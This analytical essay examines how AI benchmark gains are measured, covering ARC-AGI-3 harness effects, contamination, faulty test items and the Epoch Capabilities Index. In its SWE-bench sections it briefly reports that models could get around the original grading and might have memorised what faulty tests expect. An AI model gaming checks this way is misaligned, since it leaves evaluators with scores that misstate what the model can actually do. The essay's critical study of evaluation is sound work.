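Other features of real tests widen the margin. Questions often come in groups, and Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Scores also vary from run to run. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical testing software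 are 40 to 60% too small. A published margin of ±2 points should then be between ±3 and ±5, and the margin on a trend fitted through several such scores is also too narrow.

### The three ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI series is the most useful case to follow because its makers have tried three times to write a test that models cannot pass by practising. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the history. Chollet introduced version 1 in 2019. Each task in it shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a hidden rule that turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The average task takes a person about 30 seconds.

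It was much harder for computers. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best 2024 competition entry reached 53.5%. Language models that answer without reasoning at length still did poorly in March 2026. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a test of o3 on 100 hidden tasks. With that many tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

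Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, so that a task took people about five minutes on average. ARC Prize tried the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every task was solvable. The best entry in that year's competition, which limits computing power, scored 24%. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on version 2 and 97.5% on version 1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

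Version 3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with the small games described earlier. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and acts by pressing a few keys or clicking a cell. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration, kept 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and reserved another 55 for its competition. It designed the private games to be harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

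#### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people can solve each one. It tried each candidate game on ten members of the public and considered it for the test only if at least two finished every level, so as many as eight may have failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is consistent with how ARC Prize chose the games.

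The scores are also unusual because they depend heavily on how many actions the model takes. ARC Prize divides the human baseline for a level by the number of actions the model took, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% on that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and a model can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that finished every level but took three times as many actions as the human baseline would score only 11%. Halving the number of actions could quadruple a model's score even if it solved no additional games.

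In practice this has mattered less than ARC Prize expected. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, so a rising score mostly means the model has worked out more games.

#### The scores in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games at the March launch, 0.50%. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. These three results are effectively the same, because with 55 games, and levels within a game that depend on one another, the standard error of such a score could be as large as one percentage point.

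Then the scores rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, and Astra scored 62.7% at the start of September. The best score before Astra was about 30%, so Forrester's figure of about 1% was out of date by the time Astra appeared. Luck in the choice of games could not plausibly explain a rise from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### One model with two scores

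Astra's 62.7% came from the notes-only harness, which ARC Prize calls the Standard harness. In the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning, its best score on the same semi-private games was 99.9%. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own products, and it summarises the record when that gets too long.

OpenAI had learned why this matters by watching Sol play in July. Sol had to work out the game again at every move, because it could see its past actions and brief notes but not the plans behind them. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. That is a severe handicap in a game whose rules the player has to learn from experience. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting with no extra reasoning, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

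ARC Prize found that Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%), which supports this explanation. With reasoning off, Astra may work through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Many reports set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did so too. This comparison changes the model and the harness at the same time:

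| Model and games | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the model within the Standard harness accounts for about 55 of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, and then changing the harness accounts for the other 37. Sol's missing score would probably be below 38.3%, because the semi-private games are harder than the public ones. So Astra's lead is very large in either harness, which could have been shown without the false comparison.

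Which harness to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what a customer can get from Astra should preserve its reasoning, since OpenAI's products do. Someone who wants to compare models from different companies needs to test them under the same conditions, but a common harness can still disadvantage a model trained to rely on a feature the harness lacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings any customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost, but rejects harnesses designed for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

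#### Harnesses built around the games

Chollet's exclusion matters because a harness can contain much of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one for a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard because anyone can study those games. To illustrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves.

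Even so, a good harness can greatly raise scores on the public games. *VISTA* (2026) describes one that lets the model work with images of the game, and Sol scored 99% with it. The same model has now scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 99% on the same 25 games. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of these versions. Some of the puzzles are spatial and lose part of their difficulty in text, so this doesn't prove that Gemini could already reason well enough in March. But it suggests that part of what looked like an inability to learn was trouble with the format.

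#### When the published baseline moves

Developers choose the settings for most of the scores they publish, including scores for rivals' models. TNW reports, citing Fortune, that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for Astra after publishing it. The post first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, then 78%, and finally 83%. The first edit widened the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 by about ten points, though neither model had changed.

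Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running a test under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave Fortune a more innocent explanation, that the model version, harness and grading are often still changing in the hours before a launch. Some of OpenAI's edits also favoured Anthropic. Chen proposes that companies state what they changed, which would help whether or not they meant to raise the score.

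### Faulty questions

A score can also rise because someone repaired the test. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from a public software project and then runs tests on the model's fix. Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, OpenAI audited 138 that its o3 model had failed. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that 82 of those (59.4%) had faulty tests. A programmer who wrote only correct fixes could therefore have scored as little as 84%. Leading models were near 80% when OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, so lack of ability could explain little of the remaining gap. A score well above 84% would be suspicious, since the model might have remembered what the faulty tests expect.

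After OpenAI's decision, many developers turned to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but it had similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an audit that repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Models could also get around the grading in the original version, which the new version prevents by checking each fix in a clean copy of the project. Leading models scored about 23% when the original benchmark came out, and frontier systems now solve almost every task, but the increase reflects both better models and the repairs to the test.

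FrontierMath needed correction too. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The Chinese outlet QbitAI puts the best score at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 at about 5%, and Astra's score on the corrected set at 97.6%. The two scores are on different sets of problems, but even if faults had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, and the 2025 model was as good at those as at the rest, its corrected score would have been only about 9%. Nearly all of the rise is therefore either real improvement or the result of a cause other than the corrections.

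Running the older model on the repaired test avoids such guesswork, but researchers can't do this if the developer has withdrawn the model. Once both models score near 100%, rerunning the test is pointless, and researchers have to link it to a harder one.

### Leaked answers

Contamination is harder to repair, because nobody can remove a question from a model that has already learned it. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its bugs and their fixes are on public websites. *Cross-Context Verification* reports that one research group found models could recall the relevant file paths up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for projects outside the benchmark. Another group found that in about a third of successful fixes, the bug report or its comments already contained the solution.

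*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much contamination affects scores by identifying contaminated tasks and recalculating the results of the ten best systems without them. On SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by up to 11.8% of their value, which would take a system from 75% to about 66%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test, they fell by up to 55.9%. Systems that used the same model in different harnesses lost similar amounts on Multi-SWE-bench, as one would expect if the memory is in the model. These figures are estimates, because removing tasks can also make the remaining set harder.

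The losses were largest on difficult tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, they exceeded 20% for bugs that take a person one to four hours and stayed below 10% for quicker ones. This conflicts with *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which argues that hard questions are less likely to leak because specialists write them in controlled settings. That may be true of a test like FrontierMath, but the hard bugs in SWE-bench Verified are as public as the easy ones, and remembering a fix helps a model more when it can't solve the bug by reasoning.

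Contamination inflates a model's score but doesn't necessarily inflate the difference between two models' scores. If both models trained on the same leaked answers, much of the advantage cancels out. The measured change is most misleading when the answers appeared online after the older model was trained but before the newer one was, which is quite likely over a period of one or two years.

Developers have begun to screen for memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation from Claude Opus 4.7's headline scores. This makes the score a better measure of ability, but two models with different exclusions are no longer scored on the same test.

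### Practice for the test

A model can benefit from preparation even if no test question has leaked. ARC Prize describes how this could work for versions 1 and 2 of its test. A developer asks a model to invent thousands or millions of similar puzzles, has it solve them, checks the answers automatically, and trains it on the successful reasoning. The model then has little left to learn during the test because it has practised on so many puzzles like the ones it contains.

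ARC Prize believes that frontier models had such practice, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, Gemini still translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code ARC-AGI uses. This makes it very likely that Gemini had been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that.

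People who practise for an exam get better at it, and some of the improvement may carry over to other work. But ARC Prize thinks practice defeats the purpose of its test, so it made the private games of version 3 unlike the public ones. The format has been public since March 2026, though, and The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after that. Anthropic has not explained why the model's score rose to 30.2%.

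### Public questions against fresh ones

One way to detect these problems is to write new questions and see whether scores fall. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compared new multiple-choice questions with established benchmarks by hiding one of the wrong options and asking the model to reconstruct it. The exact wording of a wrong answer doesn't follow from the question, so a model that produces it has probably seen the item. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all reconstructed the hidden option much more often for the established benchmarks than for the new questions.

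The most relevant experiment for ARC-AGI-3 is by Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*. They built 17 private games in which the player draws a path across a grid and has to discover hidden rules about which paths are allowed. The games run on ARC Prize's software and use nearly the same scoring rule, but the rules are new, and the model gets the board as text, so it doesn't need to interpret images. Each game has 20 levels, and each model played every game five times, which gave it 1,700 levels to solve. The Witness score below covers the first five levels of each game:

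| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Witness score | Witness levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 22.8 | 203 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0 | 262 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6 | 405 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6 | 389 |

From Sol to Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 55 points and the Witness score by less than 5. Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but no higher on Witness. If the ARC-AGI-3 results reflected a general improvement in learning unfamiliar games, one would expect larger differences on Witness.

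The new models look better in the last column. Opus 5 solved twice as many levels as Opus 4.8, and Astra solved about 50% more than Sol. Astra also finished all 20 levels in 10 of its 85 runs, which Sol never did. So the gains are real, but much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Comparing odds roughly adjusts for the different starting points. From Sol to Astra, the odds implied by the ARC-AGI-3 score grew about twentyfold, while the odds of solving a Witness level grew by a factor of 1.6.

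Ning had reported a similar pattern in July, using earlier Witness results for Opus 5. On a game with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before making its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this was consistent with the model having been trained on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Kamradt is right that one game could be a lapse, but the later results cover 17 games.

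A November experiment, by contrast, found no drop in scores on new material. For *Continual-ARC* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 candidate games, each designed to differ from the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Opus 5.5 then solved all 112 levels it played in the new games and all 100 it played in the public ones. However, the same model wrote and played the new games, several of them are versions of well-known puzzles, and no person has tried them. Because the model solved every level it played in both sets, the test also couldn't have revealed a moderate difference between them.

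### Whether tests fall because developers aim at them

Critics say that past tests became saturated because developers targeted them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) compares scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with the roughly 23% that comparable models got on SWE-bench Pro, and attributes much of the drop to contamination, though it concedes that the Pro tasks were also longer and harder. It also says the Pro tasks came from commercial code that was not public, but *SWE-Bench Pro V2* says that the projects behind its tasks, and their fixes, were public before the models it tested appeared. The drop is therefore weak evidence about contamination, and models have since solved almost all of the repaired tasks.

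Enthusiasts reply that models come to do well on each new test too. ARC-AGI-1 was about five years old when reasoning models did well on it. Models then took 16 months to reach 90% on version 2, and less than six months to reach 99.9% on version 3 in the more generous harness. In July the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, extrapolated from Sol's 7.8% and expected saturation by the end of the year, which was a good forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

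But both sides predict this history. Models will saturate each new test if they are getting better at everything, but also if developers aim at whichever test is famous, because a new test becomes a target on the day it comes out. Another saturated public benchmark therefore gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

A test in a format that no developer knew about while training either the old model or the new one would separate general improvement from targeting. New questions in a familiar format can reveal memorised answers, but not practice with the format. The older model should score somewhere in the middle of the range, to leave room for a gain, and both models should run in the same harnesses. If the newer model gains about as much on the unknown test as on the famous one, targeting can't explain much of the improvement. If it gains almost nothing, the critics are right that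 targeting explains most of the gain on the famous benchmark.

Witness is the closest to such a test so far, and its result lies between the two predictions, somewhat nearer to the critics'. But it is a single family of puzzles, and the gains on it may be unusually small for reasons unrelated to ARC-AGI-3. Developers have also known its format since September. If the next models improve sharply on new Witness games but not on a comparable unannounced test, that would be strong evidence of targeting.

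## Joining many tests into one scale

Subtracting one model's score from another's measures the difference in their ability only if the test is neither too easy nor too hard for either model. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, so GSM8K is too easy to show how much better GPT-5 is. OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems in the style of an American mathematics competition, was too hard to measure GPT-4, which got 1%. GPT-5 got 87% on it, according to Epoch AI.

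Examiners face a similar problem when they need to compare the marks of pupils who sat different papers in different years. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Suppose Ana sat only the 2024 paper, Ben sat only the 2026 paper, and each got half the marks. If a third group of pupils sat both papers and did much worse on the 2026 one, that paper is harder, and Ben is probably the stronger pupil. Examiners can also link the papers by including some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both.

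Two AI models that took different tests can be compared in the same way, through other models that took both. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model capability, does this for dozens of benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind, which makes some of the models the index ranks, paid for that work, and two of its researchers took part.

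### The formula

The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how capable the model is compared with how hard the benchmark is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the score is 50%.

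Take a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140:

| Model's capability (C) | α(C − D) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | −1 | 27% |
| 150 | 1 | 73% |
| 170 | 3 | 95% |
| 180 | 4 | 98% |

Raising capability from 130 to 150 adds 46 percentage points to the score, going from 150 to 170 adds 22, and going from 170 to 180 adds only 3. As *A benchmark is a sensor* points out, a benchmark is most sensitive to models whose capability is close to its difficulty. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of the questions, the model at 180 gets about 95% and looks like a model at 170. The same errors lower the estimated capability of the model at 150 by only about one point.

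The slopes of real tests differ a lot. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of ability.

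The formula also shows how a model tested on two benchmarks links them. Suppose a model scores 73% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both benchmarks have slopes of 0.1. The model's capability is then 10 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. If an older model scored 50% on the old benchmark and a newer model scored 50% on the new one, the newer model is 20 points more capable, even though the two models share no test.

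Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score instead, because many benchmarks have no published results for each question.

### How Epoch AI fits the index

The fit starts from a mostly empty table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible results. Epoch AI's *Overview* now lists 41 benchmarks. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup for each benchmark. The others come from benchmark makers, independent leaderboards and model developers, which often use different harnesses for different models.

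A program then starts with rough estimates of every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope. It calculates the formula's predicted score for each filled cell, compares it with the real score, and adjusts the estimates to shrink the gaps. The 2025 version minimised the sum of the squared gaps, plus a small penalty on extreme values. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any rise in the fitted capabilities over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption of progress.

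The test scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 50 to every C and every D changes no predicted score, because only the difference between C and D matters. Doubling every C and D while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort to 150. A model at 170 is as far above GPT-5 on this scale as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though equal steps on the scale may not represent equal amounts of progress.

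#### Uncertainty

Ho and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in a model's score by moving that model's capability away from its best-fit value until the whole fit became 5% worse. This shows which models' scores the data barely constrain, but the 5% limit is arbitrary and does not correspond to any particular probability.

In early November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which finds the range of values that are plausible given the scores, rather than a single best set. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch made the change to better justify its uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. A model's published ECI is now the mean of its plausible values, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so noisier benchmarks count for less. The two reference models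 have no intervals because their scores are fixed at 130 and 150.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities assume that the formula and the recorded scores are correct, with no separate allowance for leaked benchmarks or for companies withholding bad results.

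#### Missing results and best settings

The fit estimates each model's capability only from the tests that model has taken. Missing scores matter little if the gaps are random, but if a developer publishes a model's six best results and withholds the four worst, the index will overrate that model. Epoch AI reduces this problem by testing models itself and by using leaderboards that publish results whatever the outcome. It currently also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts the benchmarks on a common range.

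Even so, missing results can reverse a close comparison. In the 2025 edition, GPT-5 did better at high reasoning effort than at medium on both OTIS Mock AIME (91% against 87%) and FrontierMath (27% against 25%). Yet its ECI was 149.6 at high effort and 150 at medium, a difference too small to be meaningful. Either high effort did worse on other benchmarks, or the two settings were not tested on the same ones.

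That edition gives each reasoning setting its own ECI and uses each model's highest score in the series of records. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. Part of any rise in the series may therefore come from developers letting their models reason for longer.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, beating the previous record of 169, held by Astra. Earlier scores come from older editions. ProPakistani gives the values from June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point.

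| Model | Released | ECI | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 | 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | set by definition |
| o1-mini, high effort | September 2024 | 136.8 | 2025 |
| o1, medium effort | December 2024 | 140.8 | 2025 |
| o3, high effort | April 2025 | 144.3 | 2025 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | August 2025 | 150 | set by definition |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | before June 2026 | 160 | June 2026 |
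| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | November 2026 |

The change over a period is the best score at its end minus the best score at its start. For the six months to 9 November 2026, the nearest baseline is GPT-5.5 Pro and the rise is 14 points. Over twelve months, the baseline is GPT-5 and the rise is 24 points. Over twenty-four months, the baseline is o1-mini and the rise is about 37 points.

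The formula can turn these distances back into test scores. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, o1-mini would get 21%, GPT-5 50%, GPT-5.5 Pro 73% and Fable 5.2 92%. Such a benchmark would have been hard in late 2024 and would be nearly saturated now.

These changes depend on the exact dates, especially over the shortest period. On 8 November the record was still 169, and the rises over the same three periods would have been 9, 19 and 32 points. One release raised the six-month figure by more than half, but the twenty-four-month figure by only about 15%. The start date also matters, because GPT-5 was already three months old at the start of the twelve-month period. Spread over the fifteen months between the two releases, the 24 points come to about 19 points a year. A two-year comparison starting in mid-December 2024, just after o1 came out, would show a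 rise of 33 points rather than 37.

#### Scores from different editions

Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so adding a new model or benchmark can change the ECI of a model that nobody has retested. The switch to the Bayesian method moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Epoch AI's page on Astra listed its score as 167 in September, but by November the score was 169. Subtracting the September score from Fable 5.2's 174 would give a gain of 7 points over Astra, while the November edition shows a gain of 5.

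The twelve-month change is more reliable because GPT-5 is a reference point whose score has been 150 since the index began, although Epoch AI says it may revisit its reference points. The six-month change compares a score from the June edition with one from the November edition, and could easily be two points too high or too low. Taking both models' scores from the latest edition avoids this error, though it may mean replacing a figure that someone has already quoted.

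### Weak links between old and new models

The index can compare GPT-4 with Fable 5.2 only through a chain of models and benchmarks, and some links are weak. In the 2025 edition's table of results on three mathematics tests, only five entries have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and two of those are versions of GPT-4. All five got between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. These scores show that OTIS Mock AIME is much harder, but they are poor evidence of how much harder.

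The size of the gap then depends on tiny differences in the scores. If both tests had a slope of 0.1, GPT-4's scores of 92% and 1% would put their difficulties 70 points apart. If GPT-4 had scored 2% on the competition problems instead of 1%, which a few lucky answers could have achieved, the gap would be 63 points.

Epoch AI relies on more than this pair, since it has benchmarks of intermediate difficulty that many models from both periods have taken. Its current rule also helps, because a model needs four mid-range scores and neither 92% nor 1% would count as one. But many of the index's scores on older benchmarks come from developers' own reports, so its estimates for 2023 depend more on such reports than its estimates for 2026 do.

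The newest benchmarks have the opposite problem. When almost every model scores near zero on a test, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of such benchmarks. If so, the fit could also overestimate the capability of the first model to do well on one, until more capable models have taken that benchmark.

#### Perfect scores

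Perfect scores cause a more technical problem, because the Bayesian method describes the noise in the scores with a beta distribution, which only allows values strictly between 0 and 1. Epoch AI therefore enters a score of 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this arbitrary choice affects the results.

The value used to represent a perfect score can change a model's estimated capability. Suppose a model's only result is a perfect score on the benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, and that the benchmark has a moderate noise level (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for a model expected to get half the questions right). The best-fitting capability is about 184 if the perfect score is entered as 99.9%, and about 189 if it is entered as 99.99%. No test with a few hundred questions can distinguish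 those two scores. A real model has other results that pull its estimate towards a sensible value, so the effect on its ECI should be smaller. The effect will be largest for the strongest models, because they have the largest number of perfect scores, and these models also determine the latest change in the series.

### What is in the pool of benchmarks

The ECI measures capability on the benchmarks Epoch AI has collected. Ho and colleagues say that their set, though diverse, is probably tilted towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, but it can only choose from existing tests. Many of these cover mathematics and programming, partly because a computer can check the answers.

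The effect of the tilt is easier to see if we treat the index as a plain average. Suppose a new model improves by the equivalent of 20 points in mathematics and 5 points in everything else. The index rises by 12.5 points if mathematics makes up half of the pool, but by only about 9 if it makes up a quarter. The scores don't determine which mix is right.

The number of benchmarks in a field can also be arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers are the same. Fitting the scale to results for individual questions could avoid this.

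Despite these problems, a single number predicts most scores fairly well. It accounts for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, and a model may score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. An outside project, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, replaces the single number with four.

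#### Benchmarks written for the models of the day

Researchers usually write a new benchmark when models start doing too well on the old ones, and they look for tasks that current models fail. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* criticises the index partly because its tests keep changing in response to the models they measure. If researchers keep finding tasks that suit the next generation of models, the later part of the scale will reflect whichever abilities happen to improve in those models.

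Epoch AI could check for this by refitting the index for each new model, using only benchmarks that predate the model's training. If the rise from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 stayed near 24 points, the choice of new benchmarks could explain little of it. However, the estimates would be much less precise because many of the older benchmarks are nearly saturated.

#### Practice and leaks

Combining tests dilutes the effect of a problem with any one of them. If a leak inflates one of a model's ten results by the equivalent of 20 points, its ECI rises by roughly two. Combining tests gives no such protection if a developer has trained the model for all ten kinds of test. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index can overrate models for this reason. It cites some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI makes open-weight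 models look closer to the best closed models than they are.

The index therefore avoids the problem of saturation, but not the problem of developers targeting particular benchmarks. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose far more than its score on the less familiar Witness games, and averaging many famous benchmarks would not reveal such a difference if developers had prepared for most of them. Harnesses also introduce error, because the index combines scores from tests run under different conditions. Epoch AI calls its method an early attempt and lists making scores truly comparable as one of the things that still need work.

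### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, publishes another widely quoted single number, its Intelligence Index. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes it as a composite of ten tests of economically useful tasks. If every model takes every test, a composite of a fixed list needs no chain of links. It is also easier to check, because a reader can see which of the ten results raised a model's total.

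The two indexes also cover different kinds of work. Three of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index require models to act over many steps: GDPval-AA uses realistic work tasks, Terminal-Bench Hard uses programming tasks, and Tau2-bench Telecom simulates customer service. GDPval-AA gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rating of 1932 for Claude Fable 5 in June. Epoch AI leaves out tests with Elo ratings because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

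The fixed list becomes a problem when its tests saturate. Suppose an index is the plain average of ten tests, and a model averages 60% on eight of them and 98% on the other two, for an index of about 68. The publisher then replaces the two easy tests with harder ones on which the model gets 30%, and its index falls to 54, although the model hasn't changed. Comparing an older model's score on the first version with a newer model's score on the second is therefore misleading. A fair comparison requires running the older model on the two new tests. If the publisher rescores only recent models, comparable scores go back only as far as the oldest of them.

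A fixed composite is therefore simpler for comparing models a few months apart, as long as both scores come from the same version. For a change over two years, the ECI is more useful despite its weak links, because it was designed to keep working when its tests are replaced.

With either approach, a model's score can include answers from another model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch, Claude Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in the index because Anthropic's safeguards had flagged them. The result describes what a customer would get from the two models together. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, refusals and handovers affected 9% of the tasks. Fable 5 scored 53%, more than seven points ahead of the next model. A tester who counted those tasks as failures could have reported a score several points lower. Such differences in scoring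 also affect the ECI when Epoch AI uses scores from outside testers.

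## Whether the gains are broad or confined to some abilities

A combined index can rise by the same amount whether a model gets slightly better at everything or much better at mathematics alone. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. To find out how broad the gains are, researchers have studied which scores rise and fall together and reported a separate score for each ability.

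### How many numbers describe a model

Factor analysis is a family of methods for finding out how many numbers per person are needed to predict most of a set of test scores. Suppose a hundred pupils sit exams in French, history, physics and music. If the same pupils do well in all four, one number per pupil is enough to predict most of their marks. If pupils who do well in one subject are no more likely to do well in the others, predicting their marks takes a separate number for each subject.

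Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted sum of the four marks that captures as much as possible of the differences between pupils. This sum is called the first component. The more of the variance (the spread in the marks) it explains, the better one number can replace the four. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on.

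If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. For four tests, that is 92.5% if r is 0.9, 62.5% if r is 0.5, and 25% even if the tests are unrelated.

### Krakauer's 39 models

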